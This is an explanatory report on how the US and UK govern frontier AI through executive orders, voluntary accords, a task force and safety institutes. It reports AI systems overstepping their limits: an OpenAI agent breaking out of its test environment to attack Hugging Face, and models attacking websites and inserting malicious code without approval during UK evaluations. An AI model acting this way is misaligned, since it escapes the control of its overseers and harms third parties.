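# Executive action in place of legislation for self-improving AI and bioterrorism risk

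## What does it mean to govern by executive action instead of statute?

A government can control a technology through statute or executive action. A statute is a law that a legislature passes, and it binds companies and individuals until it expires, the legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down. Executive action is action that a president or cabinet, or an agency under them, takes without a new statute. It ranges from an informal understanding with a company to a binding order under a decades-old law.

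In the United States, Congress has passed no law that requires developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, to test them for dangerous abilities and report the results. Two presidents have instead dealt with those developers through pledges, executive orders and, in September 2026, an accord that six technology executives signed at the White House. The midterm elections of November 2026 gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the next Congress. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists federal safety standards, independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports among the proposals in circulation, but reports no clear consensus among lawmakers on which ideas could become law. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties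 for compulsory rules on frontier models, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any statute uncertain. For a while at least, most federal policy on frontier models may come from executive action.

### The two risks

Self-improving AI does a growing share of the research and engineering that produces its successors. Full recursive self-improvement would need no human work, but lawmakers have started to use a looser version of the idea. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill called the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, which the roundup describes as AI systems helping to build new models "with little human involvement". The fear is that each generation of models speeds up the next until dangerous abilities arrive faster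 than people can check for them.

The other risk is AI help with biological attacks. This risk depends on uplift, which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools already available. A model that repeats a textbook gives very little uplift, but one that can work out why a novice's experiment failed might give a good deal.

AI self-improvement happens inside a few companies, through internal deployment (a developer's use of a model in its own work), possibly long before any release or without one. Officials have only a few companies to deal with, but they can see almost nothing unless those companies show them. A rule that takes effect when a company releases a model may therefore come too late. A biological attack requires physical materials as well as advice, and an attacker has to obtain those materials and handle them competently, so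 a government can also act on laboratories and on the firms that sell synthetic DNA. But there are many suppliers in many countries, and one careless seller can undo the caution of the rest. An agreement among half a dozen chief executives could in principle cover most of the companies that matter for self-improvement, but it would cover only the AI part of the biological risk.

### The instruments

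In the American system, a bill becomes a statute when both houses of Congress pass it and the president signs it, or when Congress overrides his veto. Only another statute can then change it.

An executive order is a president's written direction to federal agencies. Neither the Constitution nor any statute defines such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them (Richards 2021, *Executive Orders*). An order has legal force only if it rests on the president's own constitutional powers or on authority that Congress has delegated by statute. It therefore binds agencies first, and it binds a private company only if the underlying power extends to that company.

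A president can revoke an earlier executive order by signing a new one. In 1992 the first President Bush required most federal contractors to post notices telling workers that they need not join a union. Clinton revoked that order in 1993, the second President Bush revoked Clinton's order in 2001, and Obama revoked Bush's in 2009. In AI policy, President Biden signed a broad order on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Congress can also cancel an order's legal effect if the order rests on power Congress delegated.

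Agency rules are the most durable form of executive action, but also among the slowest to make. Where a statute lets an agency write rules, a valid rule binds the public "to the same extent as a congressional statute", according to an appeals court quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). To make a rule through notice and comment, the agency publishes a proposal, typically takes comments for at least 30 days, reviews and answers them, publishes the final rule and then generally waits at least another 30 days before it takes effect. Repealing a rule requires the same steps, so a new president cannot revoke it by signature alone. Courts can vacate a rule, and Congress can overturn it by a fast-track resolution or refuse money to enforce it. Agencies can skip notice and comment for military and foreign affairs functions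 and for matters relating to grants and contracts, and a good part of AI security policy is likely to fall under these exceptions.

Agencies also issue guidance, which explains how they interpret the law or plan to use their discretion. They can issue or withdraw it quickly, and it generally isn't legally binding. Companies often follow it anyway, because the office that wrote it may also enforce the law. Courts sometimes consider the practical effects of guidance, not just how the agency labels it. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) describes a case in which a court agreed to review Environmental Protection Agency guidance on air-pollution monitoring despite the agency's usual disclaimer, because state permit authorities had to act on the guidance and companies that needed permits would face legal consequences.

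Finally, a government and a company can make a voluntary agreement, which either can abandon unless they write it as an enforceable contract. The accord of September 2026 is an example. Its signatories promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee all three. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable and that Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories also left important terms open. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord provides for no common auditor and no single method of testing.

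### Carrying out, bridging and replacing

The same executive instrument can relate to legislation in three ways. It can carry out a statute in which Congress has decided what it wants and left the details or timing to others, as when Trump used the Defense Production Act in April 2020 to keep meat plants running. It can serve as a provisional measure while the legislature works on a law. Or it can take the place of a statute that nobody in government is seriously preparing, and only this third use counts as substitution. A critic who objects to executive action in general, without distinguishing these uses, is objecting to most of what governments do every day.

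Executive action meant to serve until legislation passes is hard to distinguish, at the start, from executive action that replaces legislation. In July 2023 seven AI companies promised the Biden administration that they would test their systems internally and externally before release. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* presented these promises as a step, with an executive order in preparation and bipartisan legislation to follow. Eight more companies joined that September, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) repeated the plan. The order was issued in October, but the legislation did not follow, and the measures announced as a bridge became, in practice, the federal policy. The order was revoked fifteen months after it was issued.

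Executive action can replace legislation without anyone choosing that outcome. A working arrangement, even a weak one, gives legislators a reason to spend their time on something else, and each year without a statute makes the arrangement look more normal. To judge whether a measure is a temporary step toward legislation, one can check whether a bill is moving and whether the measure has an end date or a provision for a law to replace it. The June 2026 executive order, which set up a voluntary review of frontier models, has neither an end date nor such a provision. The September accord does a little better, since it leaves open the possibility of putting its measures into law later.

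Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) predicts that standards companies develop voluntarily may become requirements in later regulation or government purchasing. If so, a future statute could take some of its provisions from company pledges.

Congress's silence has occasionally turned a stopgap into law. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a presidential power to reserve public land that no specific statute had granted, partly because presidents had issued at least 252 such orders and Congress had let them stand. Congress later replaced that implied power with an express and narrower one. Richards notes that courts find this kind of acquiescence relatively infrequently, and a few years of AI orders are a short record compared with 252 land orders. The political drift seems to me more likely than a court ruling to make a stopgap permanent.

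All this assumes a president who may face a hostile Congress. In a parliamentary system such as the United Kingdom's, the government usually controls the legislature, so if it relies on voluntary agreements for a long time, that is more often because it has chosen not to legislate than because it cannot.

### How hard can the executive push?

Suppose a government wants a developer to report the result of one dangerous-capability test. The test might measure whether a new model gives novices real help in making a pathogen, or whether it can do a week of AI research on its own. The developer has the result but would rather keep it private. The executive can apply increasing degrees of legal compulsion, and the consequences of refusing change at each.

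Under a voluntary pledge, the government asks the developer to promise a report. A developer that declines to sign faces no legal consequence. Microsoft's chief executive, for example, attended the September 2026 meeting but did not sign the accord. The pledge also carries no penalty for a developer that signs and then withholds the result, though the broken promise might become evidence in an investigation. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to make sure that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. If a developer doesn't sign or withholds the result, the government lacks that information. The Congressional Research Service raises the same problem with the June 2026 order, whose coverage may have gaps if major developers stay out.

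**Informal pressure.** An official calls the developer's chief executive, says how disappointed the president would be, and perhaps mentions pending decisions that affect the company. The developer can refuse without breaking the law, but it risks disfavour, which is hard to quantify and hard to challenge in court. Arnold & Porter observe that the June order states no consequence for companies that stay out, which leaves agencies room to develop incentives. Pressure without any legal power can move even very large companies. Lau and colleagues recount that in November 2026 Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. Within six days the board reversed course, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors. The scale ranks actions by legal force, and a telephone call can sometimes achieve more than a formal order.

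**Conditions on contracts and grants.** The government makes the report a condition of buying AI services or funding research. A developer that refuses loses the money but can still build and release the model. The threat may be decisive for a company with large federal sales, but it doesn't affect one that sells nothing to the government. The president's power to set such terms is also limited because Congress controls spending. Richards describes a 2018 appeals court decision against Trump's order withholding federal grants from "sanctuary" cities, which limit cooperation with immigration enforcement. Congress had not authorised that condition, and the president could not add it himself. An earlier court struck down an order that barred federal contracts with employers who permanently replaced lawful strikers. A reporting condition would need a basis in the laws governing procurement or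 the particular grant.

**Binding order under an older statute.** The government demands the result of a capability test under a law that Congress passed for another purpose. A developer that refuses risks whatever penalties that law provides, though it can argue in court that the law does not cover capability tests. A president can impose requirements this way, but a successor can revoke them. Biden's 2023 order imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, according to Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*, and Trump's revocation ended them in under fifteen months.

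A judge would start with the text of the existing statute the president relied on. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld Trump's restrictions on entry from certain countries because the immigration statute let the president decide whom to exclude, when, for how long and on what conditions. Richards adds that presidents generally have more leeway in national security and foreign affairs than in domestic policy. Lawyers could argue that requiring an American company to hand over a test result for an American model is a national security matter or a domestic one, and the outcome would depend heavily on which statute the president used.

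**Claimed constitutional power.** With no statute to cite, the president might order the report as commander in chief. If the developer refuses, officials must either back down or try to take the records. If they try, the company will sue. The leading precedent is from 1952, when President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to avert the effects of a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court held the order unconstitutional. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion, which has guided courts since, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain in a "zone of twilight" when Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, and at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress.

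Truman's power was at its lowest ebb because Congress had already provided ways to seize plants and he had used none of them. As long as Congress says nothing about capability tests, a president who demands a test result can at least argue from the zone of twilight. Once Congress sets a procedure for getting such reports, a president who prefers a different one is in a much weaker position. A modest statute could therefore narrow what the executive may claim on its own authority, even as it gives officials a firmer right to the report. The developer would have to hand over the result or face the penalty Congress had set, and the next president could not cancel that duty by executive order, though he could neglect to enforce it.

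## What has the White House done about frontier AI without new legislation?

Since 2023 the White House has acted mostly at the weaker end of that range. Under two presidents, it has produced two executive orders on the dangers of frontier models, a national plan, two sets of company promises and a task force. Of the two orders, only Biden's put a legal duty on developers.

### Biden's order and its revocation

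President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in October 2023. Most of it directed federal agencies to complete tasks within a set number of days. It also required developers to report to the government, under the Defense Production Act of 1950.

In January 2024 the agencies told Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, that they had finished everything due within 90 days. Akin's *White House Announces Key AI Actions Following October Executive Order* (2024) lists some of the results, including a drive to hire AI specialists across the government and a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which offers researchers computing power, data and models. In July 2024 the White House (2024) announced that agencies had also completed the 270-day tasks on schedule, and that Apple had joined the 15 companies behind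 the voluntary commitments of 2023. The agencies were reporting on their own work, so these announcements don't show how well it was done. Still, Biden got a long list of tasks done in nine months without a vote in Congress.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended its reporting duty. Three days later he signed a replacement that directed officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order, undo anything that hindered American leadership in AI, and write a national plan.

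### The AI Action Plan

The US government published its *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) in July 2025. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the drafting, received more than 10,000 public comments and is responsible for carrying out the plan, according to a hearing paper from the House Science Committee (2026). The plan assigns work mainly to federal agencies. According to the law firm Skadden's summary, *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), one part of the plan uses export controls, intellectual property protection and national security screening to guard against foreign adversaries who try to exploit American AI.

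A plan has less force than an order because it only states what an administration intends. An agency still needs legal authority, and usually money, for each item before that item can affect a company. A House task force led by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, had already published 66 findings on AI policy in December 2024, but they did not lead to a statute on testing frontier models.

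### How the June 2026 order came about

In 2026 the administration grew more worried about the threat frontier models posed to computer systems. Anthropic had limited access to its Mythos model to a small group of partners, such as banks and big technology companies. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, feared the model's effect on the financial sector. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, who had not usually dealt with AI policy, was receptive to his concerns and helped reopen contact with Anthropic. The people most associated with light regulation were leaving. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who had been Trump's first AI czar, had moved to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an outside advisory panel, and his colleague Sriram Krishnan planned to leave by the end of June. A&O Shearman's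 *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported argument inside the administration that set fears of AI-driven cyberattacks against reluctance to burden the industry.

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May 2026, and the White House had already invited leading AI executives. He called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by the lobbying firm BGR. He signed an order in private on 2 June.

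Accounts differ on how much the text changed in those twelve days. BGR calls the signed order a scaled-back version of the draft, and the law firm Pillsbury mentions reported edits in response to industry concerns. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, finds the two versions nearly identical. So does Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, who compares the final text with a draft that Politico published on 22 May. The change that probably mattered most to developers was to the period of government access before release, which was reportedly up to 90 days in the May draft and is up to 30 in the signed order. If so, both descriptions can be right, because changing one number barely alters the text, but a three-month wait would hurt a company in a close race much more than a one-month wait.

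Sacks is the only opponent named in these accounts. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, added that safety frameworks should continue to develop "through democratic institutions", which seems to describe Congress better than a presidential order. Senator Mark Warner, the Democratic vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the order with reservations.

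### What the June order contains

Most of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* concerns computer security. In its second section, Trump gave agencies 30 days to strengthen the defences of military, intelligence and civilian government systems. He also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Participation is voluntary for companies.

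The third section covers frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the government's code-breaking and signals intelligence service) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to act. The Commerce Department's standards agency, which houses the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, has only a consulting role.

The three bodies must develop a classified benchmark to test the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting other officials. The order does not give a number for the threshold or describe the abilities that would put a model above it. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer cannot work out alone whether its model is covered, though the agencies may share their assessments with developers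 "as appropriate".

The benchmark measures cyber capability, but not help with biological weapons or skill at AI research. A model might give a novice real help in making a pathogen, or carry out much of its developer's research, and still fall outside the definition because it was mediocre at hacking. Large general models are often good at several of these things, so a cyber threshold will probably catch some models that are worrying for other reasons. Officials with access to such a model could test it for more than hacking, but the order does not call for this.

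**Early access.** The agencies must also design a voluntary framework under which a developer may ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. The developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It may also work with officials to choose which partners get the model early, with the protection of critical infrastructure in mind.

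The 30 days therefore come before a limited release like that of Mythos, which can happen well before a public launch. Because the period is counted back from a planned release, the arrangement doesn't cover internal deployment. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the access period, even though granting access is voluntary.

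Section 3 of the order says that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops agencies from citing the section as authority for such a requirement, but does not rule out one on other grounds. A later clause expressly preserves the powers agencies have under statutes. In the same month, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against a frontier model.

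Under the fourth section, the attorney general is to give priority to existing criminal laws on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud when someone uses AI to break into a computer. The section creates no new crime, and here the president is only carrying out statutes. The closing provisions make the order subject to available funding and give no one the right to enforce it in court. If an agency ignores its deadline, a developer that wants a review cannot use the order to sue, and neither can a citizen.

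The review under Trump's order is voluntary and covers only one kind of danger. PPC Land therefore overstated the similarity when it described the order as a full return to the safety review Trump had abolished 17 months earlier.

### Did the agencies finish the 60-day tasks?

A White House official told Semafor that the framework was complete by the deadline of 1 August 2026, but outsiders could not easily check this. People familiar with the plans said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details when officials invited them to a briefing a few days later, which is odd for a voluntary arrangement that depends on their taking part.

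At that briefing, on 4 August, officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish the framework. They also said they would hold a public event later that month to promote it. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) credits Axios with first reporting the decision not to publish, and describes a concern in the industry that companies that weren't briefed may not volunteer for a review whose terms they don't know.

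Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a list of hacking tests would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass the tests. These reasons apply much less to the terms on which a company hands over its model. Because both are secret, the only evidence that the agencies did their work on time is one unnamed official's word. Companies outside the small group that got the briefing also have little basis for deciding whether to take part.

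### The White House Accord

Over the summer an OpenAI agent, a model that acts on its own through software, broke out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed further breakouts, often weeks or months after they happened and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters reporting in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

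On 29 September Trump and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, met technology executives at the White House. Trump said afterwards that he and a large group of AI leaders had signed an accord. The list of signatures is short. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, name Trump and six executives:

- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic
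- Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google
- Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta
- Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI
- Jensen Huang, then chief executive of Nvidia
- Elon Musk, founder of xAI

Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) and Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* also count six companies. Larger numbers come from the guest list. Hindustan Times notes that Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD and two Palantir executives attended without signing. Later White House lists name SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX. The 2023 commitments eventually had 16 signatories, including Microsoft and Amazon, which are both absent from the accord.

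Under the first of the four commitments, each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developer intends. Business Standard reports that this monitoring covers both training and deployment, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that companies should make sure their models do not get into technical systems in unintended ways. The other three commitments, the internal team, the external auditor and the board committee, are there to check those controls, and the committee is responsible for making sure the company fixes problems.

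The accord goes further than the June order by naming biosecurity and by applying during training, before any release. It does not single out self-improvement, though a company that monitors capabilities during training would almost certainly notice if a model had become good at AI research.

The accord's weak point is that each auditor reports to the board of the company that hired it, and the reported terms don't require any information to go to the government. The terms also don't set a level of danger at which a company must stop training a model or hold it back. A truly independent board committee might still decide to do either, and directors' legal duties to shareholders could push them to take an auditor's warning seriously. But a company that ignored its auditor would face no penalty under the accord. Trump told reporters that the companies "understand that they have to self-police".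 Amodei was more guarded and said that the mechanism for dealing with the risks was "still under discussion".

On the same day, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* explains that the order covers official communications, websites and non-statutory documents but does not require changes to existing regulations, contracts or grants. The order also gave officials 60 days to propose a federal definition of the new term. The definition could matter more than the name change if it is used in later rules to determine which systems they cover.

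### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. It is a task force within the executive branch and has no powers of its own over companies. Trump said it would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure operators and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has 120 days to report, until 1 February 2027.

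The Wall Street Journal obtained the charter, and other outlets reported its contents. In Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, officials say the task force will leave risk management mainly to industry. It is to examine how companies now report hacks and breaches to the government and recommend a stronger federal response under existing authorities. Trump can extend its work past 120 days or hand its functions to an agency. Yeni Şafak's *White House forms task force to assess AI risks*, drawing on the same Journal report, adds that the group will look at possible steps by Congress. The task force could therefore recommend legislation, though that is not the charter's emphasis.

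The task force's membership suggests how likely that is. Vice President JD Vance, Bessent and Wiles are members, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is one of three vice chairs. Sacks, whose reported objections stopped the May signing, takes part from outside government. Bessent had pressed for action over Mythos. But the day before the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*, he called AI leaders' warnings of existential risk alarmist and said the laboratories must accept responsibility. These positions are compatible, because an official can take bank hacking very seriously and still give little weight to the idea that AI systems might escape human control.

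Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Clayton, speaking on television on 30 September, rejected a pause in development. He argued that consumer protection and product liability laws, along with the Justice Department and other agencies, can already deal with harms from AI. He compared the task to aviation and to his earlier work as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, where the government promoted an industry while making it safer. Neither comparison fits well with relying on existing law and voluntary promises, because Congress passed dedicated statutes for both fields, which let regulators ground aircraft and compel companies to disclose their accounts.

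The task force first met on 15 October. What is publicly known about the meeting comes from the White House, through a wire report that NDTV published as *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Members agreed to address cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". They decided to commission a report from the president's council of science and technology advisers, which Sacks co-chairs, and to develop ways for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). They did not discuss new laws or rules. That isn't quite a decision against legislation, but Trump had already rejected calls for more regulation, and a first meeting usually shows how a group expects to spend its time.

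Two days later Clayton sounded tougher, saying that Americans want the government to be "the cop on the beat" and to require AI companies to address harms. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* reports that the task force was considering mandatory incident reports. Clayton's example was a set of Anthropic agents that had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. He said officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected bodies and prevent a repeat. Such an instruction works when the company wants to cooperate and the government already knows about the incident. A reporting requirement would be for incidents that nobody outside the company has noticed, but imposing one takes legal authority that a task force does not have.

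By its 12 November meeting, the emphasis had moved back to encouragement. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief and another vice chair, described progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents, according to CNA. Members also discussed how infrastructure operators could report attacks without fear of legal consequences. Companies that share such information already rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, a 2015 statute that protects them from liability under wiretapping and surveillance rules. Even a voluntary warning system therefore relies on a law that was due to expire in December 2026 and that only Congress can renew.

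The Justice Department has also set up its own task force. Under a memorandum dated 13 October and made public on 5 November, the task force is to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI and serve as the department's contact with Clayton's group. It also absorbs an earlier unit set up after Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists among the task force's jobs guidance on how prosecutors should evaluate companies' compliance measures. That could indirectly strengthen the accord a little if prosecutors come to treat a working audit as a sign of good faith. The task force is also to advise on legislation, but only on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

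### Dates for the accord

On 3 December, members of Clayton's task force met representatives of the six companies to discuss how to carry out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* gives the timetable from the White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "will aim" for a board committee to have met to review compliance.

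These are the first dates attached to the accord, and outsiders can check some of them, such as whether a company has an auditor by New Year. The content of the minimum standards is less certain because the companies will set them internally. The controls described in the White House statement concern models that get into digital or technical systems in unexpected ways, which was the problem behind the summer's incidents. The reported milestones do not mention biology. The task force's report is due the day after the January deadline, so unless Trump extends its work, Clayton's group will have to recommend a federal role before the companies' controls have much of a record.

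## What can an AI safety institute do without statutory powers?

The external auditors in the White House accord will work for the companies that hire them, whereas an AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks. The United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Britain has the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). No statute lets either institute compel a developer to do anything, so they see an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

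The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons for not leaving this work to the companies. Developers' own safety research followed no common standard, and only governments could run national security tests, which require very sensitive knowledge. The second reason matters a good deal for biology, because a model might work out something about a pathogen that a government keeps secret. The company's staff might not recognise the answer as dangerous, and officials could not reasonably give them a list of secrets to check for.

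### How an evaluation works

An evaluation begins with an agreement on what the institute will see and when, and how it will protect the developer's secrets. The developer then gives the institute access to the model, before or after release. Evaluators run their tests, report privately to the developer and other parts of government, and sometimes publish their findings.

To estimate biological uplift, evaluators might give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then compare how well the groups plan a harmless laboratory task. To test skill at AI research, they might give the model a programming environment and a research problem, and count how often it reaches a working result without help. A model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it, so evaluators also need to test what it can do when it doesn't refuse. Developers frequently supply versions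 with reduced or removed safeguards for this purpose, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI is part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency.

A developer can stop or weaken the evaluation process at almost every stage. It can refuse to sign an agreement, or sign one and then hand over the model so late that evaluators have time for only a few quick tests. It can supply only the public version, which makes it hard to tell whether the model is unable to do a task or is refusing to. If the result is bad, it can dispute the finding or release the model anyway. The developer has least control over the tests and over what officials tell one another afterwards.

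### CAISI

The Biden administration set up CAISI in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. When the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the core job as largely the same. That job is testing frontier models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, a list that does not include skill at AI research.

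In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agreements date from 2024, had renegotiated theirs to fit Trump's AI Action Plan. The five companies do not include Meta, which the White House invited to its August briefing on frontier models, although Tom's Hardware counts them as every major American frontier developer. The agreements let CAISI evaluate models before and after release and do some of the testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can join in, and they give feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce.

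CAISI's role in government depends on the president. NIST announced in May that CAISI would be the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing commercial AI systems. Four weeks later, Trump's June order gave it only a consulting role on the classified cyber benchmark.

CAISI's leadership has been just as exposed. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic equity to become director, and the administration pushed him out after four days. White House officials were reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall replaced him. CAISI has no permanent legal standing, and by May 2026 Congress had passed none of the draft bills that would provide it. A statute could have set its tasks and given its director some protection.

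### UK AISI

Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and a clearer research role, but no more legal power. Its website describes it as a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Mondaq's *Cyber And AI Regulation In The UK* notes that the government has since abolished that department. The minister for AI now works across the Cabinet Office and an enlarged business department.

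The AI Security Institute says on its home page that it has a technical staff of more than 100, including senior former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reporter.gr's *«Μπλόκο» σε OpenAI και Anthropic πριν δώσουν νέα μοντέλα AI στη Βρετανία* puts its annual budget at about £66 million, with £240 million allotted in 2025. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, and £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats, which is a different job from testing whether a chatbot helps create them.

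The UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and gave it a stronger focus on security risks, including those to national security. Three months later the institute published a research agenda. techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) describes its mission as understanding the most serious risks and building a scientific evidence base for policymakers. Alongside the new name, the government announced a separate agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research. Another unit handled that agreement, but it means the government hopes for economic benefits from a company whose models it tests.

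Neither institute can demand access to a model or delay its release. UK AISI has said that it would not call any system "safe" or "hold responsibility for any release decisions", as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. The US Commerce Department, not CAISI, holds the export control power used against an Anthropic model in June 2026.

Whether an institute can publish its findings over a developer's objection depends partly on how it got access to the model. Anyone can test a model that is free to download, and NIST lists an evaluation of several such models, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, among CAISI's work. To test an unreleased model, the institute will probably have promised the developer some confidentiality. Even where it is free to publish, it has to consider whether the developer would then give it access to the next model.

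### What have the tests achieved?

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased leading models. In UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the British institute had tested over 30 models by October 2025. These figures show that developers have repeatedly given the institutes access to their models, but not whether the tests were any good or what happened afterwards. NIST says the agreements encourage "voluntary product improvements", but its announcement doesn't name any product that improved or say how many of the evaluations dealt with biology.

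In August 2026, according to Reporter.gr, UK AISI disclosed that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had attacked websites and tried to insert malicious code without approval during its evaluations. This finding about autonomy is useful because a test of hacking skill alone could miss that the models went outside their instructions. It also shows that UK AISI is willing to publish awkward results about the companies it depends on.

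Testing shortly before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, however, because OpenAI's agents launched it from the company's test environment. An outside evaluator who receives a nearly finished model is too late to prevent such incidents, or much of what self-improving AI may do in internal deployment. CAISI's tests of unreleased models are encouraging in this respect, but the developer still chooses which models to offer and when.

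Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a government minister telling the House of Lords that UK AISI was one of only a few organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, and that it had used this access to identify risks. Knowing about risks early can help a government prepare its own defences, but the model itself becomes safer only if the developer acts on the findings.

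Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, criticised this weakness in May 2026, telling the Commons that the institute's pre-release analysis had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*). This is a somewhat unfair test of a body that concentrates on security. Her criticism is also hard to assess because the government won't tell outsiders which models the institute has examined. In January 2026, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given access to their latest models before release, and Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

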